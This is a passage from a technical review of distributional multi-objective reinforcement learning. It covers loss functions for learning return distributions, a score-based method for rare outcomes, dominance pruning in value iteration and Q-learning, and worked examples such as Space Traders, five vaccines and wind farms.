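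That problem also affects the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Suppose again that the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the agent has two particles but sees only one sampled outcome at a time. The table gives the average of two common loss functions over the two possible samples. The squared Wasserstein distance is based on squared distances travelled, and the squared Cramér distance adds up the squared differences between the CDFs.

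| Loss | Particles at 0 and 1 | Both particles at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Wasserstein | 0.5 | **0.25** |
| Squared Cramér | **0.25** | 0.5 |

An agent that minimises the squared Wasserstein distance learns the correct mean but loses the distribution. The Cramér distance favours the correct particles.

Experiments on a chain of states confirmed this. The Wasserstein and largest-difference versions were much less accurate than the others over 25 random seeds when the agent learned from single sampled steps. Most of the gap disappeared when the agent used the known transition probabilities to build the whole target distribution. In a maze with image observations, the sliced versions of the Cramér distance and MMD were about as accurate as ordinary MMD.

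The results were different on Atari games with rewards split into several components, where the agent also chose its actions. Agents trained with the sliced Cramér distance did well, but so did agents trained with the sliced Wasserstein distance, even though they learned the distributions poorly. Debes and Tuytelaars suggest that an accurate mean may be enough for good play. A game score is therefore a poor test of whether an agent has learned the joint distribution.

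### Outcomes rarer than one particle

With 128 particles, the smallest positive probability is 1/128, or about 0.8%. An outcome with a true probability of 0.2% is therefore estimated at either zero or about four times its true probability. This matters to a patient who wants to avoid a rare but severe reaction. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) combines particles with a generative model to get around this limit.

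The SVDRL method adds noise to the returns at many levels and trains a network to estimate the score at each level. The score is the direction in which the logarithm of the noisy returns' density rises fastest. To produce a sample, the program starts with pure noise and follows the scores in small random steps while lowering the noise level. The same scores guide a set of particles, which the agent can use when it needs a quick answer.

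In the error bound for the samples, which has the form given above, the initial error is multiplied by γ each round, and the errors from all rounds add at most e/(1 − γ) in total. Haußmann and Kandemir derive e from the network's training error and the lowest noise level, for any bounded returns. The bound is loose. In their checks, the part that limits errors in probabilities was 4.4 to 34 times the measured error.

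One test of rare outcomes used a task with two objectives in which a risky action causes a catastrophe with a probability of 0.2%, 0.5% or 1%. When every method had 128 particles, SVDRL had a lower error than the best particle method in all 60 comparisons on rare events, by a median factor of 5.0 on fresh seeds. When the other methods had 512 particles, which made the amount of computation similar, SVDRL had the lower error in 40 of the 60. In one version with a true probability of 0.5%, SVDRL's estimate was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the particle methods were off by a factor of more than 100.

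Using more particles can solve part of the problem. A particle method with 2,048 particles estimated the average result in the worst 0.1% of runs with an error of 0.30, compared with 6.9 for SVDRL. SVDRL estimated the probability of the catastrophe more accurately, but it spread the catastrophic outcomes too widely.

The sampler also fails when returns take only a few exact values, as they do in the clinic, because the score then changes too abruptly for a network to learn. SVDRL has a rule for switching to its particles in such cases. In a resource-gathering game with exact returns, the particles' estimate of the risk of death was off by a factor of 1.03, compared with 1.21 for the best competitor. On four simpler tasks whose returns form a single cluster, competitors with 4,096 particles beat the sampler every time. On simulated robots, SVDRL learned the most accurate distributions in three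 of four tasks, but its average return was about the same as a standard algorithm's.

### When separate marginals are enough

Learning one distribution per objective avoids most of these difficulties. Two 51-point marginals take 102 numbers, instead of 2,601 for the joint distribution. In *Momba*, Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (August 2026) use one policy network that takes the preference weights as an input, and a critic network that predicts the distribution of the weighted sum of returns. When they replaced that prediction with one distribution per objective in a separate test, performance across seven simulated robot tasks was nearly identical.

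All of these tasks assume linear utility, for which the means are enough, so even the marginals contain more information than the agent needs. Predicting distributions seems to help by making training more stable. A plain network that predicted a distribution matched or beat a more modern network that predicted only the mean. With both the modern network and distributional predictions, Momba's policies scored 132% higher than those of CAPQL, the algorithm it extends, on a standard measure of how much of the range of possible trade-offs they cover.

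The result doesn't extend to utilities that depend on how the objectives vary together, since neither kind of critic represents the joint distribution. The two kinds led to equally good policies but contain different information. For the chronic patient who starts in A, the distribution of the equally weighted sum would show that the total never varies, while the two marginals are consistent with a total anywhere between 1 and 3. Štafa and colleagues note that their critic can in principle predict a non-linear utility, but the step-by-step learning rule may then no longer be valid. For non-linear utility, the agent would also need the accrued reward as an input.

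### From an error in the distribution to an error in utility

How accurate a return distribution has to be depends on how steep the utility function is. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the return vector by some distance never changes utility by more than L times that distance. Let X be the true return, Y the estimated one and ε the Wasserstein distance between them. If we pair their outcomes in the best way, then

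|E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)]| ≤ E|u(X) − u(Y)| ≤ L·E‖X − Y‖ = Lε.

If utility is the smaller of two scores, L = 1, so with ε = 0.05 the estimated ESR of a policy is off by at most 0.05. If this holds for every available policy, a user who picks the one with the highest estimate gets an ESR at most 0.1 below the best available. If utility is instead the product of two scores between 0 and 10, L is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, so the same ε allows an error of up to 0.71 per policy and a loss of up to 1.41.

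If a user has a minimum requirement, the estimated expected utility can stay wrong even as the estimated return distribution converges to the true one in Wasserstein distance, because utility jumps at the threshold. Suppose a policy earns (1, 1) at every step, with γ = 0.5, so that its return is always (2, 2). An agent that starts from a guess of (0, 0) estimates (1, 1), then (1.5, 1.5), then (1.75, 1.75), and so on. The Wasserstein distance to the true distribution goes to zero, but every estimate is below 2. For a user who needs at least 2 on both objectives, the estimated success rate is therefore 0% after any number of updates, while the true rate is 100%.

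The designer can detect such cases by also checking slightly stricter and slightly looser requirements. If the estimated return exceeds the threshold by at least a margin h in every objective, the true return can fall short only if the two are more than h apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most ε/h. So, writing t for the vector of minimums and adding or subtracting h in each objective,

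P(Y ≥ t + h) − ε/h ≤ P(X ≥ t) ≤ P(Y ≥ t − h) + ε/h.

For instance, if ε = 0.002 and h = 0.1, an estimated 30% chance of scoring at least 3.1 on both objectives guarantees that the true chance of scoring at least 3 on both is at least 28%. In the (2, 2) example, once updates have reduced ε to 0.002, the estimated chance is 100% for a requirement of 1.9 and 0% for 2.1. The inequality then allows any true chance from 0% to 100% for a requirement of exactly 2, so the designer can tell that the estimate of 0% there is unreliable.

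Kernel embeddings also handle sharp thresholds poorly. Mohammadi and colleagues can calculate the expected value of a sufficiently smooth utility function directly from the embedding, but a utility function with a sharp threshold requires an extra step to recover probabilities, and that step can magnify small errors. A bound on the error in the probability of every event would cover such utility functions directly. Haußmann and Kandemir prove one for each round of learning, but it applies to returns with a little noise added, and the noise can also push a return across a threshold.

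## Algorithms that find a set of policies for an unknown utility function

The methods in the previous section estimate the return distribution of one policy. If the utility function is unknown, an agent needs the distributions of many policies, and there are usually too many policies to list. In a task with two actions, two possible next states after each action and five steps, there are about 2.1 billion deterministic policies that base each action on the states visited so far. Algorithms therefore build policies from the last step backwards and discard dominated ones along the way.

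### Working backwards with sets of distributions

Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, describes such an algorithm for tasks with known transition probabilities. Multi-objective distributional value iteration stores a set of return distributions for each state and repeats three steps:

1. For each action and each possible next state, it discounts every distribution in the next state's set and adds the reward.
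2. It picks one distribution for each next state and mixes them according to the transition probabilities. It does this for every possible combination.
3. It pools the results for all actions, removes every distribution that another one dominates, and stores the rest for use in earlier states.

One test is Space Traders, the task in which a spaceship flies from planet A to planet B and back. The two objectives are success and time. None of the three ways back from planet B dominates another, so the algorithm keeps all three. Combining them with the three ways out from planet A gives nine policies, of which the algorithm keeps six.

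| Out | Back | Possible results | Success rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | Success after 22 | 100% | 22 |
| Direct | Indirect | Success after 16 (90%), failure after 1 (10%) | 90% | 14.5 |
| Teleport | Indirect | Success after 10 (85%), failure at 0 (15%) | 85% | 8.5 |
| Teleport | Direct | Success after 8 (76.5%), failure after 7 (8.5%) or at 0 (15%) | 76.5% | 6.7 |
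| Direct | Teleport | Success after 6 (76.5%), failure after 6 (13.5%) or 1 (10%) | 76.5% | 5.5 |
| Teleport | Teleport | Success at 0 (72.25%), failure at 0 (27.75%) | 72.25% | 0 |

Standard Q-learning usually got this task wrong because it chose one way back before comparing whole missions. An algorithm that passes all three options to the earlier state avoids this mistake.

The fourth policy is not on the Pareto front, because the fifth has the same success rate and a lower mean time. Some users would still choose the fourth. Suppose a user must finish within 8 units of time, loses 100 if the mission fails, and loses another 25 if it fails after a delay. The expected loss is 25.6 with the fourth policy, 29.4 with the fifth and 27.8 with the sixth. The first three policies miss the deadline at least 85% of the time.

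### Why early removal is safe

Suppose that X and Y are two possible returns from the same next state, and that X CDF-dominates Y. After the agent discounts both and adds the reward r, their CDFs at any vector v are

F_X((v − r)/γ) and F_Y((v − r)/γ).

The first is still never higher than the second. Now suppose that the action leads to this state with probability p and otherwise to a state where the rest of the policy is fixed. Let H be the CDF of the return in that other case. Writing F_X and F_Y for the CDFs after the reward and discount, we get

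p·F_X(v) + (1 − p)·H(v) ≤ p·F_Y(v) + (1 − p)·H(v).

A policy that continues with Y is therefore CDF-dominated by the same policy with X in place of Y. If p is positive, a strict difference between the CDFs stays strict. The same calculation works for the marginals, so distributional dominance is preserved too. The final set is the same as if the agent had built every policy and pruned once at the end.

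The transitivity of ESR dominance, which Hayes uses to justify repeated pruning, isn't enough by itself. Ranking returns by one user's expected utility is also transitive, but an agent can't safely prune with it. The square-root user from an earlier section prefers a certain 4 to a coin flip between 0 and 9, but prefers the flip once 16 points have accrued. An agent that had discarded the flip at the later state would lack this user's best policy. CDF dominance avoids this problem because it covers a whole class of users, and a utility function with a non-positive cross derivative still has one after we add an accrued reward to its input.

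Users outside that class have no such guarantee. A policy that returns (0, 0) or (1, 1) can be pruned early because another returns (0.1, 1.1) or (1.1, 0.1), although a user who needs success on both objectives would prefer the first policy. Changing the test at the end cannot recover it, so the designer has to choose the order before learning starts. Adding rewards, discounting and mixing also preserve the full stochastic order, because shifting or rescaling an upper set gives another upper set. An agent could therefore use the transport test at every step and keep a best policy for every increasing utility function.

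All of this assumes that the agent builds the right candidates. Step 2 picks one continuation for each next state, so the policy can't depend on a random reward that doesn't affect the next state. In Vamplew and Foale's two-step task, working backwards gives only the two policies that ignore the first reward. It misses the two that depend on it, so a user who maximises the sum of squares gets 48 instead of 64, even though CDF dominance covers this user. The designer can fix this by recording the reward as part of the next state. This creates two next states with two options each, which gives all four policies.

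### How fast the combinations multiply

If an action has k possible next states and each of them has m distributions, there are mᵏ combinations. With m = 20, the numbers are:

| Possible next states | Combinations per action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 25.6 billion |

The last row is plausible, since Hayes tested tree search for known utility functions on a random task with eight possible next states per action.

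The agent can save computation by combining the sets of two next states and pruning the dominated results before bringing in the third. This is safe, as before, because the later next states add the same amount to both CDFs. The saving depends on how many results survive each round, which can be most of them when the objectives conflict.

### Learning the distributions of a bandit's arms

In a bandit, the agent has to learn the probabilities of each arm's returns, but there are no later states from which to pass returns backwards. Hayes and colleagues propose multi-objective tabular distributional reinforcement learning. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a table with one axis per objective and one cell per possible return vector. Every pull adds 1 to the cell for the observed return vector, and dividing a cell by the arm's number of pulls gives its estimated probability.

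The algorithm first pulls each arm five times. After that it estimates the ESR set before every pull and picks one arm at random from the set. To avoid dismissing an arm after a few unlucky results, it shifts each arm's distribution upwards by a confidence bonus,

√(2 ln(n·(D·|E\*|)^¼) / Nᵢ),

where n is the total number of pulls, Nᵢ the number for arm i, D the number of objectives and |E\*| the size of the true ESR set. With five arms and two objectives, the bonus starts at about 1.2 points per objective. It falls to about 0.02 for an arm with half of 100,000 pulls.

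The formula requires the size of the set that the algorithm is supposed to find. This size has little effect on the bonus because it appears under a fourth root inside a logarithm. Replacing the true value of 2 with 5, the number of arms, raises the first bonus only from 1.19 to 1.23.

### Measuring coverage

To score the learned set, Hayes and colleagues compare it with the true one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between two CDFs at any point. A learned distribution counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of some distribution in the true ESR set. Precision is the number of correct distributions divided by the size of the learned set, and recall is the same number divided by the size of the true set. The coverage score combines them:

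F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the correct set has two arms and the agent returns both plus one dominated arm, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the score is 0.8. If it returns only the correct arms but one estimate is off by 0.02, the score is 0.5. The score therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimated distributions as well as the choice of arms. For users who require a minimum on each of two objectives, an error of 0.01 in the CDFs changes the estimated chance of meeting both minimums by at most 0.03.

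The definition has a flaw that doesn't affect this bandit. Recall counts learned distributions rather than members of the true set, so if an agent learned two near-copies of one policy and missed the other, both copies would count and the score would be a perfect 1. That could easily happen in larger tasks, where many policies have almost the same distribution. Hayes also notes in the thesis that the score can only be used when the true set is known, which rules out most tasks of practical interest.

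On the five-armed bandit from the section on which policies to offer, the average score over 10 runs reached 1 after about 100,000 pulls, according to the paper. The thesis gives 150,000 for what appears to be the same experiment. On the problem with five vaccines, the average score reached 1 after 120,000 pulls.

Most of those pulls are needed only because the tolerance is strict. The hardest dominated arm to rule out is arm 3, whose worse result has a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the same result under arm 5. About 2,000 pulls of each arm, or 10,000 in total, would nearly always reveal the difference. Hayes and colleagues also don't compare their algorithm with pulling all five arms equally often, so the experiment shows that the algorithm finds the set, but not that the confidence bonus makes it faster. With 20,000 equal pulls of each arm, the estimates for arms 1 and 5 would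 both be within 0.01 more than 99% of the time.

### Five vaccines

In the vaccine problem, a traveller must be vaccinated before entering a country and can choose one of five vaccines. Each result is a pair of scores from 0 to 5, the first for safety and the second for effectiveness.

| Vaccine | Results and probabilities | Mean return vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) 0.05, (2, 1) 0.05, (3, 2) 0.1, (4, 2) 0.8 | (3.7, 1.85) |
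| 2 | (0, 0) 0.1, (1, 1) 0.1, (2, 0) 0.5, (2, 1) 0.3 | (1.7, 0.4) |
| 3 | (1, 0) 0.1, (1, 3) 0.1, (3, 4) 0.2, (5, 4) 0.6 | (3.8, 3.5) |
| 4 | (1, 0) 0.1, (2, 1) 0.4, (3, 1) 0.4, (3, 2) 0.1 | (2.4, 1.0) |
| 5 | (0, 0) 0.8, (1, 1) 0.05, (1, 2) 0.05, (4, 0) 0.1 | (0.5, 0.15) |

Vaccine 3 has the highest mean on both objectives, so it is the only vaccine on the Pareto front. The ESR set also contains vaccine 1. One in five people who take vaccine 3 gets a safety score of 1, which never happens with vaccine 1. The probability of a result at or below (1, 3) is therefore 0.2 for vaccine 3 and zero for vaccine 1, so vaccine 3 does not dominate vaccine 1.

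A traveller with a health condition who needs a safety score of at least 2 should take vaccine 1, which always provides it. Most other travellers are better off with vaccine 3. The expected product of its scores is 14.7, against 7.1 for vaccine 1, and its expected smaller score is 3.1, against 1.85. If utility lies between 0 and 1, then by the transport test nobody can lose more than 0.2 if vaccine 1 is not offered, and the traveller with the health condition would lose exactly that much.

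### From mean vectors to distributions in Q-learning

Distributional multi-objective Q-learning (DIMOQ), by Röpke and colleagues, combines learning with working backwards. It builds on Pareto Q-learning, a 2014 algorithm by Van Moffaert and Nowé that stores a set of mean return vectors for every state and action. DIMOQ stores sets of return distributions instead and removes distributionally dominated ones.

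Pareto Q-learning was designed for deterministic environments, so Röpke and colleagues had to extend it to handle stochastic transitions. The agent first explores at random to estimate the transition probabilities, then keeps those estimates fixed. If it kept adjusting them, a policy's estimated chance of success would shift from 50% to 50.1%, then 49.9%, and the sets would fill up with slightly different versions of the same policy. During training, the agent records the rewards of each transition and updates its sets with the three steps described above.

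The agent needs a single number for each set to decide where to explore. Röpke and colleagues suggest averaging the expected utility of the distributions in the set under a linear utility function. A designer who knows more about the users can substitute a better guess at their utility function. The chosen function affects only which actions the agent tries during training and is not used for pruning.

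DIMOQ keeps the sets manageable in two further ways. It rounds the distributions to three decimals, and when a set exceeds a fixed size, it groups similar distributions into as many clusters as the limit allows. Clustering breaks the safety argument, because it can remove a policy that no other policy dominates. The experiments measure similarity by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the probability of each return vector separately and ignores how far apart the vectors are. A guaranteed return of (5, 5) is therefore as far from a guaranteed (5, 6) as from a guaranteed (0, 0). Röpke and colleagues mention the optimal transport cost as an alternative, which would treat (5, 5) and (5, 6) as similar.

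### A linear program for the convex set

To prune the DUS to the CDUS, Röpke and colleagues use a linear program, extending a 1985 method by Bawa and colleagues for a single objective. For each policy, the program looks for weights λ₁, …, λₙ on the other policies such that

- no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1;
- at every pair of score levels, the weighted average of the other policies' joint CDFs is no higher than the joint CDF of the policy in question.

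Among all such weights, it maximises the total amount by which the mixture's marginal CDFs are lower than the policy's. If this total is positive, the mixture dominates the policy, so the policy is not in the CDUS. In the earlier example with policies P, Q and R, the total for R is 0.9, so R is excluded.

The comparison has to include vectors that combine levels of the two objectives that never occur together in a return. Suppose a mixture returns (0, 1) or (1, 0) and a policy returns (0, 0) or (2, 2), each with equal probability. The mixture passes the test at all four of these vectors but fails it at (1, 1), because its return is always at or below (1, 1) in both objectives, while the policy's return is only half of the time. The mixture therefore does not dominate the policy.

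DIMOQ uses only the pairwise test during learning. Adding rewards, discounting and mixing over next states also preserve dominance by a mixture, so an agent that serves only ESR users could run the linear program at every step. If this halved the set for each of two next states, it would leave a quarter as many combinations, but each step would require many linear programs.

### Set sizes and running times

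Röpke and colleagues tested DIMOQ on random tasks of three sizes, with five tasks of each size. Each task had two objectives and one or two possible next states per action. The agent took 50,000 random walks, then trained for 2,000 episodes.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States, actions, steps** | 5, 2, 3 | 10, 3, 5 | 15, 4, 7 |
| **Limit on set size** | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| **Mean running time** | 1 min 21 s | 1 h 49 min | 17 h 1 min |
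| **Mean size of the DUS** | 13 | 372 | 639 |
| **Share in the CDUS** | 96% | 61% | 53% |
| **Share on the Pareto front** | 40% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| **Share on the convex hull** | 36% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

Even the large tasks are small enough to write out on a sheet of paper, but one took almost 28 hours on a single processor core. Röpke and colleagues acknowledge that scaling is a problem and plan to replace the tables with function approximation. They also expect realistic tasks to have more structure than random ones, which could help.

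In a large task, roughly 22 of the 639 policies are on the Pareto front, so an agent that compared only means would discard about 97% of the set. The loss to users is unknown because nobody measured how much utility each discarded policy adds, and many of these policies may differ only slightly from one another.

The set sizes also depend on the limits, and could be considerably larger without them. The final sets are larger than the limits, so the limits evidently apply to the sets that the agent passes back. With four actions, two possible next states per action and 20 distributions per next state, the final set can contain at most 4 × 20² = 1,600 policies before pruning.

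Hayes's value iteration ran on smaller problems, the largest of which was Resource Gathering, a grid world with four objectives: time, safety from attack, and two resources. The ESR set has eight policies. One collects both resources in 14 steps with a 10% risk of attack, and another does so in 12 steps with a 19% risk, a choice a user may want to make. A third also has a 10% risk but takes 16 steps. Its only advantage over the first is that any attack comes sooner, which few users would care about.

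The way the algorithm stores distributions limits it more than the number of policies does. It uses a grid with 25 points per objective, so each distribution takes 25⁴ = 390,625 cells, although none of the eight policies has more than three possible results. For tasks like this, storing only the results that occur would take far less space.

### Several agents

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A wind farm with ten turbines and five possible angles for each has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, joint actions. But a turbine mainly affects the ones directly downwind, because it slows the wind and makes it more turbulent. A coordination graph represents this by splitting the total return into a sum of local returns, each depending on a small group of agents.

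*Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that uses this structure to eliminate the agents one at a time. Suppose turbine 1 affects only turbine 2. For each of turbine 2's five angles, the algorithm compares the return distributions for turbine 1's five angles and removes the dominated ones. It then eliminates turbine 1 and moves on to the next turbine. It labels each distribution with the angles that produced it, so an operator can carry out the chosen plan.

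Early removal is safe here if the other turbines' return, W, is independent of the local return. The CDF of X + W at v is the average of F_X(v − W) over W, so if F_X is never higher than F_Y, X + W dominates Y + W.

Independence is doubtful on a wind farm, where one gust can reach every turbine. Suppose two turbines each produce 0 or 1 unit of power with equal probability. If they are independent, the farm produces at least 1 unit 75% of the time. If they always produce the same amount, it does so only 50% of the time. Hayes and colleagues train a separate model for each local return, so the models don't capture this dependence. They motivate the method with grid rules that an operator must obey at all times, but the dependence can change the risk of breaking those rules.

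Each model is a generative flow, a generative model built from a series of reversible steps. It takes the angles of the group's turbines as an extra input and produces samples of power and turbulence. Unlike a grid, it can represent continuous returns without rounding them. The training data come from random joint actions in a wind farm simulator.

Hayes and colleagues tested the method on simulated farms with 4, 8, 9 and 10 turbines. For one policy on the smallest farm, they plot the learned distributions next to the true ones, and the two look alike. They say the ESR sets are too large to show every distribution, and they leave an analysis of how much computation the method needs to future work. The smallest farm has only 625 joint actions, so comparing them all directly could have shown whether the algorithm finds the right set.

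The sets may be large partly because of sampling error. A few samples at the low end can make two estimated CDFs cross, and the algorithm then keeps both policies even if one truly dominates the other. A tolerance, such as ignoring an undelivered share of 0.01 in the transport test, would remove many of these cases with a small, known loss to the user.

In the thesis, Hayes ran an earlier, grid-based version on a random problem with eight agents and four actions each. Of the 65,536 joint actions, 156 were in the ESR set, including the whole Pareto front. Local rewards were real numbers between 0 and 5, but the grid points were one unit apart, so rounding probably affected which policies the algorithm kept.

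Another test involved villages that send workers to gold and silver mines. Hayes motivates it with metal prices that change daily. But for given prices, revenue is a weighted sum of the two amounts, so a company that wants to maximise expected revenue needs only the convex hull of the mean return vectors. The whole return distribution would matter if, for example, the company had to deliver a minimum amount of each metal.

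### Who chooses from the set

None of these studies had real users choose a policy. Hayes and colleagues state that their bandit experiments cover only the learning phase. Röpke and colleagues use two formulas in place of users, one taking the product of the two scores and the other the smaller score, and calculate which policies these would choose. The wind farm paper argues that operators could use the distributions to avoid risky plans, but does not test this with operators.

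Hayes suggests that the user first look at a plot of the mean return vectors, pick the policies that seem interesting, and then examine their full distributions. This is easier than reading 156 distributions, but selecting by means first could undo the benefit of the method. In the vaccine problem, the traveller who needs a safety score of at least 2 would see that vaccine 3 has a better mean than vaccine 1 on both objectives, and might never examine vaccine 1's distribution.
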